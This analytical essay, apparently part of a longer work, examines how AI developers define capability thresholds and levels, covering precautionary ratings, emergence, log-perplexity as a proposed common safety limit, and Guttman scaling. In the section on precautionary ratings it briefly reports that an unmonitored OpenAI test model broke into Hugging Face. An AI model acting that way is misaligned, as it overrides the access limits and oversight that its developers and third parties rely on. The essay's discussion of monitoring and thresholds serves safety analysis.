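OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement describes a model that can improve itself repeatedly by fully automating AI research. OpenAI defines this by two indicators, either of which is enough. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeps up this pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of completing a generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

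Because OpenAI writes "defined as", either indicator is sufficient on its own, even though the word "indicator" suggests two signs of one condition. A developer could see one without the other. Suppose AI assistants make a company's researchers so productive that a new generation takes four weeks, while people still choose every experiment. The speed-up has occurred, but the research is not fully automated. Now suppose a company has a superhuman research agent but too few chips to run the experiments it proposes. Progress would barely accelerate.

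If the assistants count as the cause of the speed-up, both models are Critical, even though only one can do research without people. The threshold therefore has two conditions, which OpenAI uses as evidence of a third. This makes sense in a safety policy, because OpenAI is concerned that new risks could appear faster than people can identify them, and a sustained speed-up could cause that whether or not people still take part. But models can reach the threshold in such different ways that it lacks the internal unity of a stage.

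The speed-up also takes months to confirm, so a developer that relied on it would learn that a model was Critical only after several months of the rapid development the threshold is meant to control.

In July 2026 OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached even High for self-improvement. The company later said that "fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This statement addresses the idea the threshold starts from, but it would not by itself rule out a fivefold speed-up that still involved people.

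### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on laboratory biosafety levels. Since Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, an ASL has referred to a standard of safeguards, and the abilities that call for each standard have been defined separately. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons.

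Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold that requires them. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Calling Claude Opus 4 "an ASL-3 model" therefore accurately describes its safeguards, but is misleading if it suggests that Anthropic had found the dangerous ability.

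Anthropic's 2026 policy uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Like OpenAI's biology thresholds, they are ordered by how serious the harm would be. A model could be better at either kind of help, because known weapons may depend on patient practical guidance and novel ones on scientific insight.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A model that reaches a CCL may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the higher of its two thresholds, but Google DeepMind uses the word for all of its own, including some that are closer to OpenAI's lower threshold, High.

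In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind separates two conditions for self-improvement that OpenAI combines. A model reaches one critical capability level (CCL) if it has accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches another if it can fully automate the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at a comparable cost. A model that made researchers much faster but still left them directing the work would reach only the first CCL, so the rating would distinguish faster research from full automation.

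Google DeepMind also builds in a safety margin by setting alert thresholds on its early-warning tests, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches the CCL. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the CCL.

### What a precautionary rating reports

A developer gives a precautionary rating when it cannot exclude a dangerous ability with enough confidence. Let $\theta$ be the model's true ability on some scale, $T$ the threshold and $E$ the evidence. The developer applies the safeguards if

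$$P(\theta \ge T \mid E) > \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability of a missed dangerous ability that it will accept. The rating is a statement about this probability. It does not give an estimate of $\theta$.

A precautionary rating can put models in the wrong order. Suppose the threshold is 80 and tests place Model A between 65 and 75. Testers have spent less time on Model B and can place it only between 30 and 90. The developer can rule out that A has reached the threshold but cannot rule it out for B, so only B gets the higher rating, even though the middle of its range is 60 and the middle of A's is 70. If further tests narrowed B's range to between 50 and 60, B would lose the higher rating even though the model had not changed.

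Easy tests also push ratings up. Astra's perfect score on the benchmark of known flaws shows that its ability is at least as high as the benchmark can measure, but not how much higher it might be. When models reach the top of the available tests, developers are less able to rule out higher capability levels. Some of the rise in ratings over time may therefore come from a shortage of harder tests.

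The right value of $\varepsilon$ depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the expected harm from an unprotected dangerous model is 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth applying whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.1%. A model with a 0.2% probability of being dangerous would get the precautionary rating although it is almost certainly below the threshold. Underestimating a model can do harm. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

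Later descriptions of a rating can leave out the uncertainty behind it. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, which describes a decision about safeguards. In August it included Sol among the models it had "assessed" at the High threshold, which sounds like a finding about the model. Someone charting OpenAI's ratings over time could not tell from the word "High" whether the company had found the ability or only failed to rule it out.

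## The view that levels mark real changes in ability

A new model sometimes gets a different rating because it can do something its predecessors could not do at all, though ratings also change because of new tests or a more cautious developer. According to the first view of capability levels, some abilities appear over a narrow range of model size or training. A level that begins at such a point marks an ability that models below it lack. Its boundary is then a fact about AI systems, and anyone who draws it elsewhere is mistaken.

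### Emergent abilities and the dispute over scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made this idea prominent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, got almost none of these problems right. Accuracy improved little with size until 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), where it rose sharply.

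Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, a sum usually earns a point only if every digit is right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Success at each step | Average steps right out of ten | Whole answer right |
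|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

As a model's score with partial credit climbs slowly from 8 to 9.9, it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding if evaluators count only complete answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes it would take to correct each answer, and the sudden rise in scores became smooth. They also gave the models more problems and found that small models that had seemed to lack the ability were right slightly more often than chance. A model that solves one problem in 500 will usually score zero on a test of 100. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The team also made abilities in image models appear to emerge suddenly by choosing a strict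 enough scoring rule.

They did not claim that abilities never emerge, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact scoring might hide gradual progress. The dispute is about how many of the jumps remain when the scoring is improved.

Some levels mark real changes in ability, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). Earlier work had mostly compared models by size, but they compared them by loss, the average error in predicting the next token. They trained models of several sizes on the same data and tested versions saved during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size. On four of the twelve tests, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. The same pattern appeared with smooth scores, such as the probability a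 model assigned to the correct choice. On the other tests, performance improved steadily from the start.

These results are compatible with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, since the two teams used different tasks. Smooth scoring removed the jump in arithmetic but left a threshold in some exam questions, a point where the flat curve starts to climb. That threshold is a good reason to begin a level where an ability first appears. Improvement after that point is gradual, so the results give no reason to draw more boundaries further up, such as one between Competent and Expert.

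The performance curves for the four tests also bent at about the same loss. Because the abilities appeared together, this is some evidence of internal unity, but it is weakened by the overlap between the tests. Two are multiple-choice exams of general knowledge, one in English and one in Chinese, and the other two are a set of school mathematics problems and its Chinese translation.

### OpenAI's thresholds in log-perplexity

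*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, makes a much broader claim about loss. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that this one measure largely describes a "stunning" range of capabilities. He says developers first create a model's abilities by pretraining it to predict a very large body of data, then elicit those abilities through prompting, further training on examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards.

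OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one of 90% adds only 0.11. Averaging over all the tokens gives the log-perplexity, so a lower figure means better prediction.

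OpenAI takes its test text from a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each score. The last two rows follow The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The second column converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token.

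| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought, or written step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

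The differences look small because they are averages per token, but they compound over a long text. When the score falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability that a model assigns to a typical 100-token passage rises by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about three million. A slight improvement in prediction could therefore plausibly determine whether a model can sustain a long proof.

Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. When it moved to a model with a score of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread.

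Pachocki stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who made the same point more bluntly, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

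This lack of foresight fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. But it also means that OpenAI can match abilities to scores only after seeing what its models do, so the scores could not have served as levels whose abilities were known in advance. An ability can also surprise people without appearing suddenly. If nobody knows how loss relates to skill at finding software flaws, that skill will surprise people even if it grows at a constant rate.

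The published scores don't show a break at any particular point. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.08 apart, so ability could improve gradually between them, and "below 0.8" has no lower limit. A better test would be to take saved versions of one model at, say, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, give each the same further training, and score their mathematics with partial credit. If most of the gain came between two neighbouring versions, that would be strong evidence of a real boundary.

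The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has a related weakness. Pachocki does not say which new ability to expect, so almost any impressive one would fulfil it. If OpenAI named an ability now and measured it below and above that range, the forecast could fail, and its success would be much stronger evidence.

### What log-perplexity leaves out

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes at length. The measure does not capture progress made outside pretraining, which is the most serious of the four for the view that his scores mark stages. He writes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

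Mowshowitz observes that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's own graph, although the models are almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (everything after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. For most of three years, OpenAI's models gained a great deal of ability while their scores hardly changed. Log-perplexity must therefore have correlated only weakly with how good the models seemed in practice during these years, although Raschka finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

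Pachocki answers that pretraining had already created the ability and that post-training brought it out. GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought productively at 0.91, which prompted OpenAI to develop its later reasoning models.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability "latent" only if it can be brought out without further training. The answer depends on a broader sense of the word, because Pachocki counts reinforcement learning as elicitation. With enough reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do things it could not do before in any useful sense. If every later gain counts as latent in the base model, no result could show that post-training had created an ability.

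The same problem affects the new abilities below 0.8. The models with these abilities also had more advanced post-training and better tools than GPT-4 had in 2023, so the score alone may not explain the difference. OpenAI could separate the causes by giving an old base model and a new one the same modern post-training. If the old model still failed at open mathematics problems, that would support a threshold in loss. If it solved many of them, that would suggest post-training explains more of the difference.

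### A common scale for different developers

Pachocki proposes using log-perplexity and other measurements to set common limits for AI developers, as well as using log-perplexity to trace the history of OpenAI's models. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone showing that they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He hopes for an industry standard that starts with one limit and eventually includes a series of them.

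Simple ideas in AI research have often gone unnoticed for years, and Pachocki worries that AI could find many of them "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring methods improve. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the plan. But Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the plan.

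Such limits would not need to coincide with real breaks. Developers could sensibly agree to pause at 0.70 even if abilities improved at the same rate on both sides of it, because the purpose is to stop before the next surprise, wherever it lies. Pachocki's argument for limits draws on abilities that he believes are new in kind, but developers would choose where to set the limits.

Levels would also have to mean the same thing at every company, and Pachocki concedes another weakness here. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. A model trained on more code will probably predict OpenAI's code better than an equally capable model trained on less. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief has also said that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

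Another difficulty is that developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a log-perplexity, or average error per token, of 0.90 on it, for a total error of 900. A second tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens. A model that uses the second tokenizer and predicts the file equally well also has a total error of 900, but its log-perplexity is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though the two models in the example predict the file equally well.

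This could also affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected the figures for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it didn't, and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, the graph understates progress after GPT-4, and some of the flat stretch up to GPT-5.2 is an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

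Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the tokenizer problem. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Pachocki believes that developers willing to be open can find ways to compare their base models. Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies can wait, since the most useful information at first is how the score changes across one company's successive models. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a common limit cannot work until scores can be compared between companies.

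Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural measure to set limits around. Another METR staff member, who posts as Tenobrus and was giving a personal view, doubted that it was exactly the right measure but thought limits based on it would be much better than limits on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of chips. A limit on chips would miss those gains, but log-perplexity would reflect them, at least when they come from pretraining.

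### Low perplexity and wrong answers

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Some months before his post, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* how far perplexity can diverge from performance on such tasks.

The team, from Google DeepMind, studied a simple task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones exactly. They proved that if a model of the standard design can confidently copy some endless pattern at every length, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with log-perplexity almost as low as on the pattern. The proof works because changing one digit in a very long string barely changes what such a model computes, so the model treats the altered string as if it were the original.

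For example, suppose a model has learned to copy a row of zeros and gives each zero a probability of 99.9%. If the input is 999 zeros followed by a one, the model still predicts a zero at the end, so its copy is wrong. But the large error on the last digit is averaged over 1,000 digits, so the log-perplexity is only about 0.008, which is close to perfect. Veličković and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a small model they trained themselves and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

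Averaging accuracy across characters can hide a complete failure in tasks such as writing an exploit, where one wrong character among thousands may be enough to stop the program from running. All-or-nothing scoring would count that as a failure, although it can also hide steady progress.

Confidence causes trouble too. Consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right with frequency $a$, and always gives its chosen answer the probability $1-\gamma$. Veličković and colleagues write its log-perplexity as

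$$-a\ln(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 80% has a log-perplexity of 0.50, where lower is better. A model that is right 85% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 99% scores 0.70. The second model is more accurate but scores worse because confident mistakes raise log-perplexity sharply. A limit based on log-perplexity could therefore place the two models in the wrong order.

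It is uncertain how much of this applies to OpenAI's measure. The proof shows that misleading strings exist but not that they are common in real code. Pretraining also pushes a model to match its confidence to its accuracy on text like its training data, so large mismatches should be rarer on such text than in the example. Veličković and colleagues followed many saved versions of a model as it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Choosing by perplexity gave the wrong version mainly when the test data differed from the training data. Comparisons between developers would often involve such a difference.

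The fourth weakness on Pachocki's list concerns the lowest possible score. It is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 eliminates half of the error a model could still remove. If it is 0.30, the same fall eliminates only a fifth. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. In Stevens's terms, log-perplexity may have equal steps as a measure of prediction, but it is at best ordinal as a measure of intelligence. Limits spaced 0.05 apart would therefore not mark equal steps in what models could do.

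### When small gains have large consequences

A change can be sudden in its effects even if the ability behind it grew gradually. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, at which models "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems suddenly become possible. This is one user's impression, but if he was right, his line does not correspond to a threshold in OpenAI's measure, because GPT-5.2's log-perplexity had barely changed from GPT-4's.

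Gradual progress can produce a line of this kind. If a program takes an hour to write by hand, and having an AI write it and checking the result takes 30 minutes, a failed attempt still leaves the programmer with the full hour of work. Using the AI therefore saves time on average only if it succeeds in more than half of its attempts. A small improvement in the success rate, from 48% to 52%, is enough for a sensible programmer to switch from writing such programs herself to delegating them.

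Learning the last missing step of a task can have a similar effect, making a model much more dangerous even when most of its improvement came earlier. Imagine a cyberattack with five steps. Over two years, a model's success rate at each of the first four rises from 50% to 95%, but it always fails at the fifth, so it never completes an attack. If it then learns to do the fifth step half of the time, about 41% of its attacks succeed. If it had learned the same skill two years earlier, only about 3% would have succeeded.

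The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra may be partly of this sort, since Sol produced only parts of exploits while Astra produced complete ones. Completing an exploit may matter more to an attacker than all the progress before it, even if a scale of cyber skill would put the two models close together.

Repeated attempts can also turn small gains into large ones. If an attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked, a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt gives them about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt gives them a 63% chance. A benchmark with 100 tasks and one attempt at each would probably give both models a score of zero.

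The same applies to OpenAI's mathematics problems. An open problem counts as solved only when the whole proof is right, and the problems still on OpenAI's list were those its earlier models had failed to solve. If many were similarly difficult, a modest improvement could have let the model solve a whole group of them at once. The burst of answers at 0.76 would then matter to mathematics without reflecting a comparable jump in the model's ability.

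Jumps in consequence are a good reason to set a safety threshold, because safeguards exist to prevent harm. They are a weaker reason to call a level a stage of development, because where a jump occurs depends partly on things outside the model. If better tools cut the programmer's checking time from 30 minutes to 10, delegating saves time once the AI succeeds more than 17% of the time, so a model with a 20% success rate would start to save time without having changed.

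## The view that abilities do not line up on one ladder

Even if an ability appears at a real threshold, it is a step on a ladder only if systems acquire their abilities in one fixed order. On the second view of capability levels, AI systems don't. They gain abilities in a different order from people, and one developer's models may gain them in a different order from another's. If so, a system's being at Level 4 is little evidence that it has the abilities described at Level 3. Google DeepMind's levels avoid this problem because they are percentiles, and a system that reaches a higher percentile has necessarily passed the lower ones, but most schemes describe a different ability at each level.

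Supporters of this view only need to find systems that reliably pass a harder test and fail an easier one. They don't have to show that progress is gradual or that cut-offs are arbitrary.

### Guttman's test for a cumulative order

In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman developed a way to check whether a set of questions has a cumulative order. Trochim, in *Guttman Scaling*, explains the idea with a ten-item questionnaire. If the order is perfect, someone who scores four agreed with the first four statements and no others, so every answer can be worked out from the total. Arithmetic might work the same way, since a pupil who can subtract can presumably add but may not be able to multiply.

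The test starts with a table that has a row for each person or system and a column for each test, with the test that most of them pass on the left. Guttman called it a scalogram. *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* quotes him in 1944 recommending it because it shows the whole pattern "at a glance". Here is an invented example:

| System | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
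| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In a perfect order, the passes in each row run from the left without a gap. System E breaks the pattern. It has three passes, so we would expect them to be in addition, subtraction and multiplication, but it fails multiplication and passes division. That makes two errors, one for each cell that differs from the prediction. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of cells that the order predicts correctly:

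$$\text{coefficient of reproducibility} = 1 - \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{cells}} = 1 - \frac{2}{20} = 0.90$$

The customary minimum is 0.90, which Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, credits to Guttman. The table barely meets it. Changing a single cell would repair System E's row, so another way of counting would find only one error and give a coefficient of 0.95. Linacre notes that the definition of an error is ambiguous. Guttman arranged rows and columns to produce the fewest errors, while some statistical packages later used a fixed rule based on the totals.

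A coefficient of 0.90 can also be less impressive than it sounds. In the invented table, guessing the most common result for each test, without knowing anything about the individual systems, gets 15 of the 20 cells right, or 75%. In CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, ten people answer five questions, with 5 errors in 50 cells. The coefficient is again 0.90, but guessing the most common answers gets only 60% right. CSUN therefore calculates what share of the guessing errors the order removes. The result is $(0.90-0.60)/(1-0.60)$, or 75%, in its example and 60% in the invented table, which is about the usual minimum for this second measure. Goodman's *Simple Statistical Methods for Scalogram Analysis*, an older paper that reappeared online in 2025, develops ways to test whether a coefficient is higher than it would be if the answers to different questions were unrelated.

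These checks matter for AI because the range of systems in the table affects the result. In Linacre's simulations, a coefficient of 0.90 implied that the test-takers differed widely in ability. A table that runs from GPT-3.5 to Astra would probably look orderly, since the oldest models fail nearly everything and the newest pass nearly everything. It is harder to establish whether the order also holds among models of similar ability, but knowing this would be more useful for deciding which level a new model has reached.

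### Two systems that swap places

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult academic questions from many fields. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how an unfamiliar game-like environment works. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have the following reported scores:

| System | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 30.16% |
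| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 62.7% |

If the pass mark is 60% on both tests, Claude Opus 5 passes only the exam and Astra passes only ARC-AGI-3. No order of the two tests fits both systems, because whichever test is the lower rung of the ladder, one system has reached the higher rung without passing it. But if the pass mark is 50%, Astra passes both tests and Claude Opus 5 still passes only the exam, so an order with the exam as the lower rung fits both systems.

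The conflict arises under many choices of pass mark, not only 60%. With one pass mark for both tests, it appears only between 57.2% and 62.7%. But there is no reason to use the same mark for both, because half marks on an academic exam and half marks on a set of puzzles are different achievements. If each test has its own mark, the conflict appears whenever each mark lies between the two systems' scores on that test. This allows a much wider range of marks. An evaluator who required 60% on the exam, for example, could require anything from 31% to 62% on ARC-AGI-3 and still find the conflict.

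Whenever two systems swap places from one test to another, some pass marks will produce results that conflict with a cumulative order and others will not. The order holds for all pass marks only if every test ranks the systems in the same way.

The test conditions weaken this example. A score "with tools" depends on which tools a system had, and these may have differed between developers. Astra's 62.7% also comes from one harness, and it scored far higher on another. Astra leads by more than 32 points on ARC-AGI-3, but Claude Opus 5 leads by only 6.4 on the exam, and a better search tool might reverse that. Astra would then be ahead on both tests, and the example would no longer be evidence against a single ladder. Confirming that the two systems really rank in a different order on the two tests would require running both systems on both tests with the same tools and computing budget.

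### Jagged profiles

The evidence that AI systems develop in a different order from people is stronger. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

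| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged". The models do best where they can draw on vast amounts of training data and worst at some things that people find easy. Both models scored zero on the part of memory retrieval that covers hallucinations. GPT-5 also scored zero for storing new memories, although it got full marks in mathematics, including calculus. The tests check memory storage with questions such as the name of someone met the day before. People can remember the previous day years before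 they can do calculus, so a scheme that borrows its order from human education or development may put abilities in the wrong order for AI.

However, a jagged profile does not by itself break Guttman's rule. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it passes every test that GPT-4 passes, wherever the pass marks are set. The two models could be on the same ladder, though its order would differ from the human one. But the order of abilities on that ladder depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 3 points, speed comes before reasoning, because GPT-4 passes only speed and GPT-5 passes both. If it is 5 points, reasoning comes before speed, because GPT-4 passes neither and GPT-5 passes only reasoning.

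Some of the zeros also depend on what evaluators count as part of the system. Developers make up for weak long-term memory by giving a model a very long context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and for unreliable recall by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. A long context takes a lot of computation, and in their view it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. This objection is reasonable for long projects. But if a capability is what a system can do when set up well, a model that keeps good notes has at least some long-term memory, and a score of zero understates what it can do.

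The total does not show how a system's scores vary across abilities. A system that earned 5.7 points on every ability would also score 57%, although it would be far worse than GPT-5 at mathematics and far better at remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia that severely limits it. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total, and they accept that their equal weights are only one reasonable choice. People grade the systems by hand, so two graders may disagree. The table covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not show which gaps remain in newer systems.

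*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, credits this approach with fixing its ten abilities in advance. If models turn out to be bad at memory, nobody can drop it from the list without openly revising the definition. But the definition doesn't state whether performing when prompted is enough. A model might answer every question a tester asks and never begin useful work on its own, and graders could reasonably disagree about whether to call it AGI.

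### Do different models learn in the same order?

Even if AI has its own order of development, that order could be the same for all models. Huang, Liu and colleagues at the company Cylingo tested this on a small scale in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026). They used AI judges to score how well 49 models gave emotional support. Before scoring, they predicted that three behaviours would improve sharply from the smaller to the larger models in a family, in this order: safe handling of risky situations, holding back advice when a person only wants to be heard, and matching the person's emotional tone.

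The prediction failed because safe handling never improved enough to count in any of the four families of closed models, and the other two behaviours appeared in different orders in different families. In Google's Gemini 2.5 family, they appeared in the reverse of the predicted order.

This is weak evidence against a shared order. Huang and colleagues think safe handling didn't improve because even the smallest models were already close to the maximum score. An ability that every model has belongs at the bottom of the ladder, where they had placed safe handling. The clearest evidence against their order is therefore the reversal in Gemini 2.5, which involves only two behaviours. The team also registered its prediction internally, so no outside body can confirm when it did so.

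Another result from the study shows that a model can easily seem to lack an ability it has. GPT-5 scored 2.4 points out of 10 lower than the older GPT-4.1 on holding back advice. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 in one sentence to listen and reflect and to give advice only if asked, its score rose from 5.9 to 9.3. Two judges from other companies also found an improvement, though less than half as large. GPT-5 could hold back advice but usually didn't, so a pass/fail table based on its default behaviour would have shown the ability as absent.

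The best evidence for a shared order comes from much simpler tasks. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested small open models from four families on 91 tasks, using about 20 versions of each model that its developers had released from different points in training. They recorded when each model first got more than 80% of a task's questions right. Copying text came early in every model, followed by simple operations such as capitalizing letters, then changes in word form, such as "run" to "running", and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the lowest for any pair was 0.64.

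A rank correlation of 0.81 shows a strong tendency but not a strict order. It means roughly that, for four in five pairs of tasks, the same task came first in both models. The agreement also depends on using a fixed pass mark. It fell substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach most of its own best score early without being good at the task.

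Some tasks combined others. For example, a model might have to turn "run" into "running" and then put it in capitals. We would expect a combined task to appear no earlier than its parts almost always, because it contains them. This was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the combined task appeared before one of its parts, and in 3 it appeared before both. All 3 involved giving the first letter of a word. This suggests a problem with how that task tested models, since it is hard to see how a model could use an ability it lacked.

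The models in this study had at most 13 billion parameters, and the tasks were far easier than anything in a scheme such as "Levels of AGI". Pretraining may well teach simple skills in a regular order, but that order may not continue for cyberattacks or scientific research, where developers add different training and tools and may focus on different abilities.

### The order of OpenAI's five levels

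Before the release of GPT-5, critics of OpenAI's scheme argued that its five levels describe different uses of AI and have no natural order. Many people can work independently for days without being able to solve doctoral-level problems, so Agents need not come after Reasoners. Organisations such as taxi companies and grocery shops often run without anyone who has a doctorate, so an AI might do the work of such an organisation without the reasoning that Level 2 requires. The critics saw no way to know whether a future model could run an organisation but not innovate, or innovate but not work alone for several days, and they suspected that the scheme was mainly marketing.

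They also pointed out that AI agents failed partly because developers had not yet built good enough structures, or harnesses, around the models. A better harness could therefore turn a model into an Agent without making it a better Reasoner.

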